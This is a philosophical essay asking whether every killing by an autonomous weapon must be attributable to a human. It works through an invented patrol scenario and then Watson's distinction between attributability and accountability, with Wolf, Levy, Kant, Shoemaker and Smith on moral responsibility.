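# Attributability and accountability: must every killing be attributable to a human, even when no one is punished?

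## Killings for which nobody is punished

An act is attributable to an agent when it belongs to that agent and so can count in judging them. Accountability is the further condition of being open to demands from other people, and to blame or sanction for failing to meet them. The philosopher Gary Watson drew this distinction, which is useful in the ethics of war, where most killing leads to no trial. A soldier who shoots an armed enemy in battle ordinarily commits no crime, but the shooting is still clearly the soldier's act.

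Autonomous weapons leave room for that doubt. Someone switches the weapon on, and an hour later it kills people whom that person never saw. The philosopher Robert Sparrow based a well-known case against such weapons on the premise that someone must be responsible for each death in war. This premise can naturally be read as a concern about unpunished crimes, but one can also ask whether a killing must be attributable to a human when there is nothing to punish.

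### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines it in nearly the same way. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon strikes when its sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radar signal that matches a general "target profile", such as the outline and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when.

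A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. So any sound objection to autonomous weapons as such may well apply to anti-tank mines too.

The United States draws the line in almost the same place. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that this definition sorts weapons by the operator's role, not by their technical sophistication. The wording dates from 2023 and may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days.

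It matters a good deal for the ethics whether a commander who tells a weapon what kind of thing to attack has selected the targets herself, in which case the weapon is not autonomous. The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) took the view that she has not. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) classed a weapon as autonomous even where a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair went further in September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, saying that a weapon still counts as autonomous if its users give it a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to engage. The chair contrasted this with attacking a particular formation that the users have identified themselves.

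That ruling classifies weapons in order to regulate them. A later conference extended the regulatory talks through 2028, the Turkish outlet Anews reported, with the legal form of any agreement still open. The ruling does not determine whose act a given strike is. A commander might not select a target in the regulators' sense and still be the person who killed whoever was in it.

### The patrol case

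In an invented example, the patrol case, a commander releases autonomous weapons over an area of 4 km by 4 km for two hours. The target description is "armed military vehicles". Together, the weapons may carry out up to ten strikes, and nobody reviews a strike before it happens. According to intelligence reports, enemy armour is in the area and nearly all the civilians have left.

The commander also knows the weapon's error rate. In trials under similar conditions, about one strike in a hundred hit a civilian vehicle. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in ten strikes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under one in ten. She judges that risk acceptable, given what the patrol should achieve, and the case assumes that she judges reasonably. It assumes too that her side is fighting a defensive war that it has a right to fight. (Philosophers disagree about whether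 soldiers on an aggressor's side are morally justified in killing or merely exempt from legal punishment for it, and the assumption keeps that dispute out of the way.)

Three attacks follow.

In attack A, a weapon strikes an enemy armoured car on its way to the front and kills the crew. The vehicle fits the description, the crew are combatants, and the attack is lawful.

In attack B, a weapon strikes a farmer's truck and kills him. The system had matched the truck to the description because the irrigation pipe he was carrying looked enough like a mounted gun. The trials had measured this kind of error.

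In attack C, a weapon kills soldiers who had surrendered. They had stopped their vehicle, put down their rifles and hung a white sheet over the gun. The makers had built the weapon to break off its attack at signs of surrender, and it had done so in every trial. This time, a fault that nobody had encountered or foreseen lets the strike go ahead. No reasonable testing would have revealed it.

The commander did not choose any of these people individually. She did not know that there was a farmer, or that this particular armoured car would cross the area at that hour.

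The patrol operates under fewer restrictions than most autonomous weapons in use today. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC would allow armed vehicles as targets, since a tank is a military objective by its nature, but it wants international law to keep such weapons out of places where civilians are present. B shows why, as does a related example in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a civilian bus carries troops for a while but is carrying passengers again by the time of the strike. The same paper warns that autonomous weapons directed at people would put surrendering soldiers at serious risk. So in a real inquiry into something like C, a prosecutor could answer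 "nobody foresaw it" by arguing that somebody should have. The patrol case rules out that reply by stipulation, because the hard version of C is the one in which the reply fails.

### Three senses of "responsible"

Ask who is responsible for these deaths and the answer depends on which of three things the word means.

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about. It need not be a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breaking down. In this sense the commander is responsible for all the deaths in A, B and C, since none would have happened without the release. The programmers who wrote the matching software and the weapon itself are also responsible in this sense. Causal responsibility is therefore the same in all three attacks.

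Moral responsibility requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone morally responsible means crediting that person with certain powers and capacities and seeing the behaviour as arising, in the right way, from the use of them. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but if she had no reason to expect anything of the kind, her moral responsibility, or at least her blameworthiness, is in doubt. Attack C looks much like this case, while attack B differs because the commander had a figure in front of her for exactly this sort of mistake.

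The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes being responsible from being *held* responsible, which is a response by other people, usually praise or blame. A person may be morally responsible for conduct that deserves neither. Attack A is a plausible example, because the commander did what the situation called for, and neither a medal nor a reprimand would be appropriate. Philosophers have given such conduct little attention, and have written far more about blame than about praise. The entry suggests that they may focus on blame because people often take blameworthy conduct to be liable to sanction, which makes it seem more urgent to settle when blame is deserved. This may partly explain why discussions of autonomous weapons so readily turn to malfunctions and atrocities.

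A person, or a body such as a state, is legally responsible for an event when a legal rule attaches consequences to them for it. Legal responsibility overlaps only partly with moral responsibility. A company can be made to pay for damage that no one could have prevented, and a cruel act can go unpunished because no statute forbids it.

### Why nobody faces punishment

If no court or superior officer punishes anyone for these deaths, there can be four different explanations, and two of them depend on the difference between a justification and an excuse. A justification shows that the act was permissible, while an excuse grants that it was wrong but denies that the agent is to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the study of excuses to Aristotle, whose examples include coercion and the force of circumstances. In these terms, a clerk who hands over the keys at gunpoint has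 done something she ordinarily ought not to do, but nobody should blame her for it.

Nobody is punished for Attack A because the killing was justified. The crew were lawful targets in a war that the commander's side had a right to fight, so there is no wrong to answer for.

B goes unpunished because the killing was excused. The farmer was a civilian who had done nothing to lose his protection, so killing him wronged him. The commander pleads that she took the care she owed and that a careful person could have made the same mistake. Some would call the death justified because the risk was reasonable, just as a surgeon's rare failures do not make it wrong to operate. Others would reject even the excuse. In the ICRC's view, commanders must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, over the whole area and the whole period. A commander who expects one strike in a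 hundred to go astray seems unable to make sure of that. "Excused" still fits B best, because the farmer suffered a wrong even though the commander was careful.

Nobody is punished for C because no one meets the conditions for guilt. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, so it forbids this kind of killing. But the commander, the makers and the testers did not intend or foresee it, and they did not neglect anything that would have revealed it. Philosophers call a case like this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone seemingly must be responsible for the harm although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

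The objection that C is just another excuse, namely ignorance, is reasonable, but it assumes that the commander killed the surrendered soldiers. An excuse is a plea about something one did. Someone who says "I killed him, but I could not have known" admits to killing him. When an autonomous weapon kills, whether the killing was the commander's act is precisely what is in dispute. The assumption is easier to accept in B, because she knowingly ran the risk that came about, though someone could still reject it.

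The remaining explanation is that somebody is guilty but beyond the reach of the law. None of the three attacks fits, but a variant of C does. In this variant, C2, a test officer did find the fault during trials. He understood that it could get surrendering soldiers killed, and he deleted the record to protect the delivery date. By the time investigators recover the file, he is living in a country that will not extradite him. The same people die as in C and again nobody is prosecuted, but in C2 there is someone who should be.

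### The attribution requirement

The claim under test, the attribution requirement, is that every killing in war must be attributable to a human, whether or not anyone may be punished for it.

The requirement applies to each *killing*. On any view, the commander's release of the weapons is attributable to her, but it is a separate question whether the killing of the armoured car's crew is too. The killing must be attributable to *a human*, or to several together, so attributing it to the weapon, or to a state or army with no human behind the particular killing, would not satisfy the requirement. It must also be *attributable*, whether or not anyone has attributed it. When a sniper kills and slips away unidentified, the killing is attributable to the sniper even if no one ever learns the name. Records that let investigators trace a strike can help them find out who a killing is attributable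 to, and Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the UN group's final report had dropped its references to traceability. But even a perfect record cannot make a killing attributable to a human if it was not already.

The requirement that every killing be attributable to a human is a moral one. If it is true, there is something morally wrong with a killing that fails to meet it, even when the law permits the killing and the victim was a legitimate target. Defenders of the requirement can disagree about whether a large enough gain could outweigh that wrong.

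A more familiar demand is that anyone who commits a war crime should face punishment. In the patrol case, this demand applies only to C2. A was lawful, B was not a crime given the commander's care, and in C there is no criminal. The attribution requirement applies to all four, and in that sense it is the stronger claim. But it requires less in C2, where both demands apply, because it would be satisfied if the killings were attributable to the test officer, even if he were never punished.

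The difference would be clearest if engineers removed every fault from the weapon, so that it never struck a farmer or a man who had surrendered and every strike was like A. There would be nothing left to punish, so the demand for punishment would give no reason to object to the patrol. The attribution requirement would still apply to every one of those deaths. A defender of the requirement therefore has to explain what is wrong with lawfully killing a legitimate target when the killing can't be attributed to a human. The answer is not obvious, since the crew of the armoured car would also have been killed, just as lawfully, if a gunner had picked them out through a sight.

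Any such explanation will depend on what "attributable" means. It can mean that the killing is something the commander did, by whatever means, or that it shows what she values and which ends she has made her own. An excused killing can be attributable in the first sense but not the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading of Aristotle on which his excuses pick out acts that do not reveal the agent's character. Suppose a rifleman, after every reasonable check, shoots a civilian in the honest belief that he is an enemy soldier. The rifleman killed him, but if this reading is right and extends to honest mistakes, the killing reveals nothing about the rifleman and is not attributable to him in the second sense. It would then fail an attribution requirement in that sense, just as a killing by a machine would, even though no autonomous weapon was involved.

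## Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability

The rifleman who shoots a civilian by honest mistake has killed someone, but the killing may reveal nothing about what he values. Gary Watson was mainly interested in acts that do reveal a person's values. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), he argued that philosophers use "responsibility" for two different relations, attributability and accountability. He wrote the essay partly in reply to the philosopher Susan Wolf, so the view she attacked comes first.

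### Conduct that discloses the agent

The essay opens with a remark by the American philosopher John Dewey. According to The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on the essay, Dewey held that we are responsible for our conduct because it is "ourselves objectified in actions". On this self-disclosure view, an act is a person's own when it shows what she cares about and where she stands.

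Watson himself had defended a view of this kind in 1975. On this view, a person's strongest desire may not be one she endorses. A man who compulsively washes his hands may wish he could stop, in which case the washing shows very little about his values. If the same man spends his Saturdays cleaning an elderly neighbour's house because he thinks neighbours should help each other, the cleaning is his own in a way the washing is not.

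On the self-disclosure view, hypnosis excuses a person because her conduct did not come from her own values. Most theories would say that it excuses her because she lacked control, but on this view a lack of control matters only as a sign of this. If the conduct did come from her values, it is attributable to her even if she could not have acted otherwise, and even if she had little say in acquiring those values.

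### Wolf's objection

Wolf thought this was far too little. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990) she called such theories "Real Self" views and complained that they do not explain how a person came to have the self in question. Her best-known example, from 1987, is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be a sadistic tyrant like his father. JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects, and he is happy to be a man who wants to do so. His cruelties fully express his values, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible for them, because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong.

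More broadly, Wolf argues that the self-disclosure view captures only a superficial kind of responsibility. Tracing a bad act to bad values might be no deeper than tracing a bite to a dog's bad temper, or a breakdown to a faulty engine part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Wolf as saying that when people blame someone, they judge "the moral quality of the individual herself". She thinks this judgment is fair only if the individual could have formed her values in light of what is true and good.

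Watson traced two assumptions behind this charge to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian August Crusius. The first is that the self-disclosure view links a person to her act only as a cause to its effect. The second is that, on this view, calling a person cruel or cowardly merely describes a quality she has, like calling a knife blunt.

Watson rejected both. A dog's temper may cause a bite, but the dog has not adopted biting as an end. A person who adopts an end commits herself to a view of what is worth doing, and Watson thought this already involves a readiness to defend that view. Her act carries out and expresses that commitment. Anyone who criticises the act therefore criticises her as someone who sets ends for herself, which goes well beyond noting a defect.

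Watson also required some moral understanding. Levy (2005) reports in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that, for Watson, people are responsible for their cruelty only if they have the concept of cruelty. A dog lacks that concept, but JoJo could well have it, since a torturer may know what cruelty is and see nothing wrong with it. So on Watson's account JoJo's crimes can be attributable to him. Wolf's worry about JoJo's upbringing still matters, but Watson took it to concern accountability.

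### Appraisal without a demand

Watson called the judgements that attributability makes possible "aretaic", from the Greek word for excellence or virtue. They are judgements of an agent's virtues and faults, as shown in what the agent thinks and does. Typical examples are calling someone "generous", "petty" or "spineless".

One of Watson's illustrations comes from Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher who thinks that moral responsibility requires free will. Van Inwagen described a colleague who wrote a paper denying that anyone is ever morally responsible. When somebody stole some of his books, the colleague said that it was a shoddy thing to do. Van Inwagen thought the colleague had contradicted himself, because calling an act shoddy implies that the person who did it was responsible.

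Watson thought this accusation was too hasty. To call the theft shoddy is to attribute it to a fault in the thief, which is one way of blaming him. To say that he deserves adverse treatment in return, even if only resentment, is a further claim. The colleague could accept the first claim and reject the second without contradiction. But he could not consistently deny responsibility in every sense, because he was judging the thief by the theft, and that makes sense only if the theft was the thief's own. So van Inwagen was right that the remark presupposed some kind of responsibility, but it need not have been the kind that his colleague's paper rejected.

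Most people would make both judgements about the thief who stole the books. Watson's other example is more useful because only one judgement seems to apply. A woman betrays her own ideals by taking a dull, secure job instead of a riskier one that might have made her life much richer. She has acted timidly, or at least unwisely, and her friends may well think less of the choice. But she doesn't owe it to them, or ordinarily to anybody, to lead the best life she can, so if they tried to punish her she could tell them that it was none of their business. It would be different if her timidity had also harmed somebody else.

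"Mind your own business" can mean that a particular critic has no standing to complain, or that no one else has a complaint at all. Radzik (2012), in *On the Virtue of Minding Our Own Business*, observes that people often mean the first, without denying that they are to blame. A husband who has lied to his wife may reasonably tell a stranger to keep out of it, but he is still accountable to his wife. The second meaning fits the woman who betrays her ideals. No one else has a complaint against her, although some philosophers think that she can fail herself in a serious way. *Mind Your Own Business* (2021) defends such self-appraisal as a deep form of responsibility within one person.

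Luvisotto (2021) takes an example from the novelist Marcel Proust that weakens the objection that there is always a broken rule in the background, perhaps a duty to oneself. The narrator's parents are discussing a dinner guest, old Norpois, who had said that it would not have been "seemly" to put a certain question to a nobleman. The father admits that the remark was rather trite, but the mother was delighted by it and took it as a sign of good breeding. Norpois has violated no norm, moral or otherwise, and has wronged nobody, and the parents don't want him to change his mind. They are still judging the man himself through what he believes.

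Attributability requires only a person and their conduct, but accountability always requires another party too. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, quotes Watson's remark that responsibility is "a triadic relationship" in which somebody is responsible to somebody for something.

*The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) restates the contrast as one between being responsible and holding responsible. This shorthand is convenient but can mislead, because a person can be accountable for something without anyone holding her to account. Watson allowed for this. He thought that in the aretaic sense, to judge that someone is to blame is already more or less to blame her, but that in the accountability sense one can make the judgment without blaming her. The owner of the books, for example, may decide that the thief deserves his resentment and then, out of tiredness or mercy, feel none.

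### Why sanctions require a fair chance

Watson explains the difference by the burden that accountability places on people, since its demands come with sanctions. Anyone who imposes sanctions must be able to say what authority they have to do so and what sort of sanction suits the practice, since a referee, a parent and a criminal court have different powers. Watson also thought one condition applied generally: it is unfair to sanction people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid it. Aretaic appraisal imposes no demand, so it doesn't raise this question of fairness, and a man can be judged a coward even if he never had much chance to be anything else.

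A person has had such an opportunity if she could have met the standard or could have avoided being subject to it. Levy illustrates the second possibility with a doctor who harms her patients because she lacks the skill to treat them properly. She could not have done better when she treated them, but she knew what skills the job required and could have declined it, so it isn't unfair to hold her to the standard of a competent doctor.

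Van Inwagen still sets a similar condition for all moral responsibility. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), he defends the thesis that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she has on some occasion been able to act otherwise. Watson would accept roughly this condition for accountability but reject it for attributability.

It is hard to say what counts as a real opportunity. Suppose two people each know that they have a decisive reason not to cause some harm, but each gives in to temptation and causes it. The first had the self-control to resist but failed to use it, while the second lacked it. Most people would blame only the first. But in a 1977 paper on weakness of will, Watson doubted that there is any difference between failing to use self-control and lacking it. He thought nobody could explain why the first person failed to use her self-control without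 implying either that she had changed her mind or that she lacked the capacity. He proposed asking instead whether a person has normal powers of self-control.

The philosopher Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, thinks that the ordinary distinction between failing to use a capacity and lacking it still holds. On his account, someone who has a capacity but fails to use it would have succeeded in a range of situations very like the actual one, whereas someone who lacks it would not. As Smith describes Watson's proposal, people with normal self-control have no excuse even though they could not have acted otherwise at the moment of temptation. That fits badly with the fairness condition, which requires that everyone who faces sanctions had a real chance to avoid them. The condition is easier to meet if Smith is right.

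The fairness condition also helps explain an apparent double standard in Wolf's view of praise and blame. She holds that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if she was psychologically unable to do anything else, but that someone who cannot respond to moral reasons does not deserve blame. People can lose their reputation, their liberty or even their life when they are blamed, while praise rarely harms anyone, so people need much less protection from unfair praise.

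Watson extended the argument from punishment to blame itself. Resentment and indignation are unpleasant to receive, so he treated them as a kind of sanction. The Fourth Heaven objects that people also blame the dead, who feel nothing, and the thick-skinned, who don't care. If blaming a dead tyrant makes sense, it can't be because it is fair to make him suffer. This objection seems right, and it weakens the argument wherever blame does its target no harm. It barely weakens the argument about imprisonment, dismissal or public disgrace, the sanctions that matter most for killing in war.

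### The case of Robert Harris

Watson had already run into the problem in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), before he had the two terms for it. The essay discusses Robert Harris, who killed two teenage boys in San Diego in 1978 to use their car in a bank robbery, and afterwards ate the rest of their hamburgers. Many readers feel something close to revulsion at this. Then they learn that Harris's father beat him as a child, his mother rejected him, and he was raped repeatedly in a youth prison as a teenager. The revulsion becomes hard to sustain, but it doesn't go away.

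On the later distinction, each reaction concerns something different. The murders were attributable to Harris because they showed very clearly how little other people's lives mattered to him, and were not a lapse or seizure. His childhood does not change this. If anything, it explains how he became so callous, and that explanation assumes that he was callous.

The story casts doubt on Harris's accountability, and Watson gave different reasons for the doubt in his two essays. In 1987 he stressed that blame is a form of communication. Resenting someone means addressing a moral demand to him, and we presume that he can understand it. If Harris's upbringing had destroyed his grasp of why other people matter, blaming him would lose its point. In 1996 Watson appealed to fairness. He suggested that we hold back from blaming an offender brought up in squalor and violence because we think that he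 has already suffered too much and that the same upbringing would probably have corrupted us too.

The thought that the offender has suffered too much is weaker than the thought that anyone would have been ruined. The Fourth Heaven asks how anyone would measure "too much" suffering, and it is hard to see why suffering in itself should end a person's liability to blame. A man with a terrible childhood and an excellent grasp of morality might still be fully accountable for a murder. The thought that anyone would have been ruined is more relevant because it suggests that the offender had no reasonable chance to become someone who would respect the standard.

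The case does not prove that Harris himself had no such chance. Many people survive abusive childhoods without killing anybody, and California, which executed him in 1992, evidently did not accept his childhood as an excuse. But one can coherently believe both that the murders were fully his own and that it was unfair to make him suffer for them, which is enough to show that attributability does not entail accountability.

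Watson later went a little further in this direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2011 he allowed that a person with a serious moral impairment can still commit the kind of wrong that blame responds to, even if the impairment undermines that person's accountability for it.

### Bad without being blameworthy

Levy objects that Watson and his allies mislabel badness as blameworthiness. Everyone can agree that Harris was a bad man and that his acts showed it, but Levy thinks we should be able to call someone bad without calling him blameworthy. He therefore rejects attributionism, the view that a person is responsible for whatever is attributable to her because it shows what she is like. He thinks that responsibility requires control, and that control requires knowing what one is doing.

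Levy sets sanctions aside at the start. By "responsible" he means that it is appropriate to have attitudes of praise or blame towards the person, whether or not anyone expresses them or acts on them. His argument therefore doesn't depend on Watson's point about the unfairness of burdens.

Levy's example of a bad but blameless agent is Phineas Gage, a sober and hard-working railway foreman. An explosion in 1848 drove an iron rod through Gage's skull, and in the usual telling he became dissolute and antisocial. T. M. Scanlon, a leading attributionist, holds that if such a change is permanent and the person does not reject his new attitudes, they are his and he is responsible for them, but not if the change is temporary. Levy asks us to imagine a neuroscientist who makes a man worse by removing some brain tissue, which she keeps in a fridge. It would be strange if whether the man is to blame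 for what he does today depended on whether the fridge keeps working, so that she can put the tissue back tomorrow.

Levy also argues that a person can't flout a moral requirement he doesn't grasp. Suppose science discovers that plants suffer when people pick them. Then everyone who has ever picked a rose has caused suffering, and perhaps acted cruelly. But nobody would be to blame, because nobody had reason to suspect that plants suffer. Levy thinks that a psychopath who cannot see why other people's pain matters is in much the same position.

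Attributionists have a good reply to this last step. The rose-picker doesn't know she is causing pain and would presumably be upset to find out, whereas the psychopath knows and carries on. In a passage Levy quotes, Scanlon says that someone who cannot see why an injury to others should count against his action "still holds that this doesn't count against it". His victim has good reason to object to that attitude, however he came by it. Some attributionists add that blame is best understood as moral protest, and that a victim can reasonably protest against contempt even when the offender could never have learned better.

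Levy replies that someone who cannot grasp the victim's claim no more rejects it than a tsunami does. This seems too strong for a man who plans a killing, knows what it will do to the victim and thinks a car is worth it. Levy is more convincing about Gage and the fridge. Attributionists could drop Scanlon's test of permanence, but they would then need another account of when a changed character is the person's own.

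The objection does less damage to Watson than to Scanlon and to Angela Smith, who on Levy's reading hold that attributability is all the responsibility there is. Watson already has a kind of blameworthiness that requires a fair chance to do better. What remains between him and Levy is largely whether aretaic appraisal deserves to be called blame, or a form of responsibility at all. Luvisotto, in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, argues that it does count as genuine responsibility. (Smith herself ties responsibility to answerability, the condition of being open in principle to a demand for one's reasons.)

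A defender of the attribution requirement can concede the label to Levy, since he grants that conduct can be attributable to someone who isn't to blame for it. But if attributability only allows people to grade one another's characters, as Levy describes it, why would it be morally important that every killing provide something to grade? A killing that reveals nothing about anyone's character might be less informative than others without being any worse.

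### Authorship without expression

In Watson's sense, an act is attributable to an agent when it expresses what she values. This thick relation, expression, differs from the thin relation of authorship, which requires only that she did the act. In an ordinary accident, a person is the author of what she did, but the act doesn't express what she values.

Levy mentions a passenger who steps on someone's foot on a crowded subway and says, "Sorry, I didn't see you there." She is letting the other person know that she meant no harm, and Levy takes her to be denying responsibility. But she isn't denying that she stepped on the foot. The same apology would be baffling from a passenger at the other end of the carriage. So the act is hers, although it does not show what she cares about. (If the train had lurched and thrown her onto the foot, even authorship would be doubtful, since falling is something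 that happened to her.)

The same is true when the accident is fatal. A driver is sober, attentive and well within the speed limit when a child runs out from between two parked cars, and she hits and kills him. She killed the child, but nobody can learn anything about her values from his death, except that she wanted to get somewhere by car. She will probably feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, a special kind of distress at having been the one who did it, which a passer-by who saw the accident would not share.

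This kind of case limits how far Watson's argument applies. His argument that attributability licenses appraisal depends on the act expressing something about the agent, and the driver's act does not. Someone might hold that a killing must be attributable to a human so that others have a person to judge by it. Authorship is not enough for that, because others could learn that the driver did it and still have nothing to judge her for. If authorship matters morally, it must be for some other reason. The commander in the patrol case could also turn out to be the author of the farmer's death only in this sense, with the killing expressing nothing about the commander.

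An act expresses a person's values only if that person is its author. A man may read about a murder and be delighted because it is exactly what he would have liked to do. His delight is attributable to him and reflects very badly on him, but the murder is not attributable to him, however well it matches his values.

Whether accountability also requires expression is less settled. Watson describes the blame involved in accountability as a response to the faults that aretaic appraisal identifies, so on his account the act must express a fault. Reis-Dennis disagrees, and argues that "shallow" acts, which reveal nothing about the quality of a person's will, can be blameworthy even in the sense that makes resentment appropriate. Suppose a second driver glances at her phone once in twenty years of careful driving, and in that second kills a cyclist. The glance is poor evidence of what she values,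 although one could argue that it expressed a brief disregard for other people's safety. The cyclist's family would still hold her to account. Reis-Dennis seems to be right about cases like this. If so, a person can be accountable for a death because she authored the act, broke a standard and had a fair chance to keep it, whatever her character is like.

### Kant on two kinds of imputation

Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction two centuries before Watson, in the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). For Kant, to impute an action to someone is to judge that she is its author, or free cause, so that it counts as her deed and falls under laws. If the judgement also carries the legal consequences of the deed, the imputation has rightful force, and only a judge or a court has the authority to make it. An imputation without those consequences merely appraises the deed.

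Like Watson's account, this account distinguishes judging that an act is someone's, and assessing it, from making that person bear consequences for it, which requires authority. For example, a historian can impute a murder to a long-dead king whom no court will ever try.

But unlike Watson, Kant does not loosen the conditions for mere appraisal. Both of his kinds of imputation require a free author, and they differ in who judges and in what follows from the judgement. Harris would therefore be a harder case for Kant. If Harris's childhood had really destroyed his freedom, not even an appraising imputation would be in order. Kant also measures the deed against a law, whereas Watson's aretaic appraisal is about the sort of person who did it. Kant's view is therefore closer to authorship than to expression, though it demands more than the thin relation because the author must be free.

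In the same introduction, Kant also defines a person as a subject to whom actions can be imputed, and a thing as something to which nothing can be imputed. If a weapon is a thing in this sense, no killing can be imputed to it. Kant holds that the bad results of a wrongful action can be imputed to the person who did it, but the bad results of doing what she was strictly obliged to do cannot. So for Kant, an action can be a person's deed even if some of the resulting harm cannot be imputed to her.

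The table sets out authorship, expression and accountability, with what each requires and licenses.

| Sense | What it requires | What it licenses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The agent did it, by whatever means. It need not show anything about her values. | Saying truly that she did it. Any further moral significance needs a separate argument. | The careful driver who kills a child |
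| Expression (Watson's attributability) | The agent did it, and it shows what she values or which ends she has adopted. She needs some grasp of the relevant moral concepts, but need not have been able to avoid the act. | Aretaic appraisal, such as calling her cowardly or cruel | The woman who betrays her own ideals |
| Accountability | Someone has the authority to make a demand of the agent, she can understand it, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the sanction. Watson also requires a fault that the act expresses, which Reis-Dennis disputes. | Demands, resentment and sanctions | The thief who takes the philosopher's books |

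## Smith and Shoemaker on whether responsibility has one sense or several

Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, and the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker claimed that T. M. Scanlon and his followers had treated two of these kinds as one and ignored the importance of the third. Angela Smith, whose own view owes much to Scanlon, replied in a 2012 article with the same title that there is only one kind, answerability. Shoemaker and Smith disagree about whether an act can be attributable to someone, in a way that amounts to moral responsibility, when it would make no sense to ask that person for her reasons.

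In Shoemaker's scheme, conduct is attributable to a person when it comes from the motives and commitments that make her who she is, whether or not she is aware of them. Other people may then call her generous or cowardly. She is answerable for conduct when others can ask for and assess the reasons she took to justify it. She is accountable when others may hold her to account for flouting a demand that defines their relationship. For Shoemaker, that means sanctioning her, whether with an angry word or something much worse. His attributability and accountability are close to Watson's two senses of responsibility. Smith thinks answerability covers all of moral responsibility.

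### The rational relations view

Smith set out her theory, the rational relations view, in 2005. On this view, a person is responsible for something if and only if it has a rational connection to her evaluative judgements, meaning her judgements about what is worth doing, wanting or caring about. It makes sense to demand a justification only when there is such a connection. "Why are you so rude to waiters?" can be a request for a cause or a justification, but "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause, because a person's height doesn't depend on what she thinks of being tall.

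Smith applies this test to deliberate action and also to most beliefs, desires and emotions, to what people notice, and to many things they fail to do without meaning to. Suppose a manager never notices that one of his staff is miserable. He has not chosen to ignore her, but what he notices depends partly on what he thinks important, so she can intelligibly ask him why he didn't notice. Smith rejected the common assumption that people are responsible for their attitudes only if they can trace them to their own choices in *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, an early statement of the view.

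On this view, a person can be responsible for an act without being at fault. Someone who is answerable for an act is open to moral criticism if it violates a moral norm, but not every act does. A woman who gives her savings to a hospital is as answerable for that as she would be for gambling them away.

Smith also says the person must be open to the demand "in principle", because there may be nobody in a position to make it. If a man reads his dead brother's private diaries, the brother can't object, and perhaps it is no one else's business. The man is still answerable, because reading them is the sort of thing he could intelligibly defend. He need not have thought about his reasons at the time or remember them now, as long as he had them and it is reasonable to expect him to defend them. Similarly, a soldier can be answerable for a killing when the witnesses are dead, or when the only people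 asking about it have done the same thing.

Kiener (2023) describes a person as answerable when it is fitting for her to explain, justify or excuse her conduct because of its connection with her moral agency, rather than because doing so would have good effects. An air-crash investigator who questions a mechanic purely to prevent the next crash is not demanding this kind of answer, and the mechanic can be very helpful without being answerable for anything.

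Smith welcomed Shoemaker's word "answerability" because it made clear that, contrary to critics such as Levy, she was giving the conditions for blame in a full sense and not merely for judging people's characters.

### Attributable but not answerable

Shoemaker took his first counterexample from Smith's own work: a man fears spiders although he sincerely believes they are harmless. Each attitude reflects a judgement, so Smith can say that the man is answerable for each. But he doesn't judge that it is good to have conflicting attitudes, so it would be pointless to ask him to justify having both. People still hold one another responsible for being irrational. Shoemaker infers that the man's irrationality is attributable to him although he is not answerable for it.

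Smith answers that the man with the spiders is responsible for his irrationality simply because he is responsible for the two attitudes that make it up. She compares irrationality to selfishness. Selfish people seldom think that they are selfish, let alone that selfishness is good. Someone who calls a man selfish is criticising the way he puts his own interests first, and the man's selfishness is not a further thing for which he must be separately responsible. Similarly, a critic who calls the man with the spiders irrational is demanding reasons from him, by telling him that his two judgements can't both be correct and that he should reconsider them.

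This seems a good answer about spiders, since the man's fear is unjustified by his own standards. It is less convincing as a general account of irrationality. Smith notices that selfish attitudes are objectionable one at a time, whereas two conflicting attitudes may each be unobjectionable alone. She suggests that one of them must be mistaken and therefore unjustified. But people can be justified in believing something false. A historian who has checked every sentence of her book may reasonably believe each one, and also that so long a book contains an error somewhere. At least one of those beliefs is false, though she has good grounds for them all. So Smith still has to explain what is wrong with holding conflicting attitudes when neither is at fault on its own. The question may also matter morally, since *Responsibility for Rationality* contains a defence of the view that being irrational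 can itself warrant moral blame.

Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, discusses a similar case with more at stake. A man knows that no evidence supports his racist attitudes, but they still lead him to insult people. Few of those people would stop asking him why he insulted them just because he said that he didn't believe the insults either. Smith would agree with them, because she thinks that what people sincerely avow does not settle what they treat as a reason. Someone with egalitarian opinions, in her view, may still take a candidate's race as a reason not to hire him.

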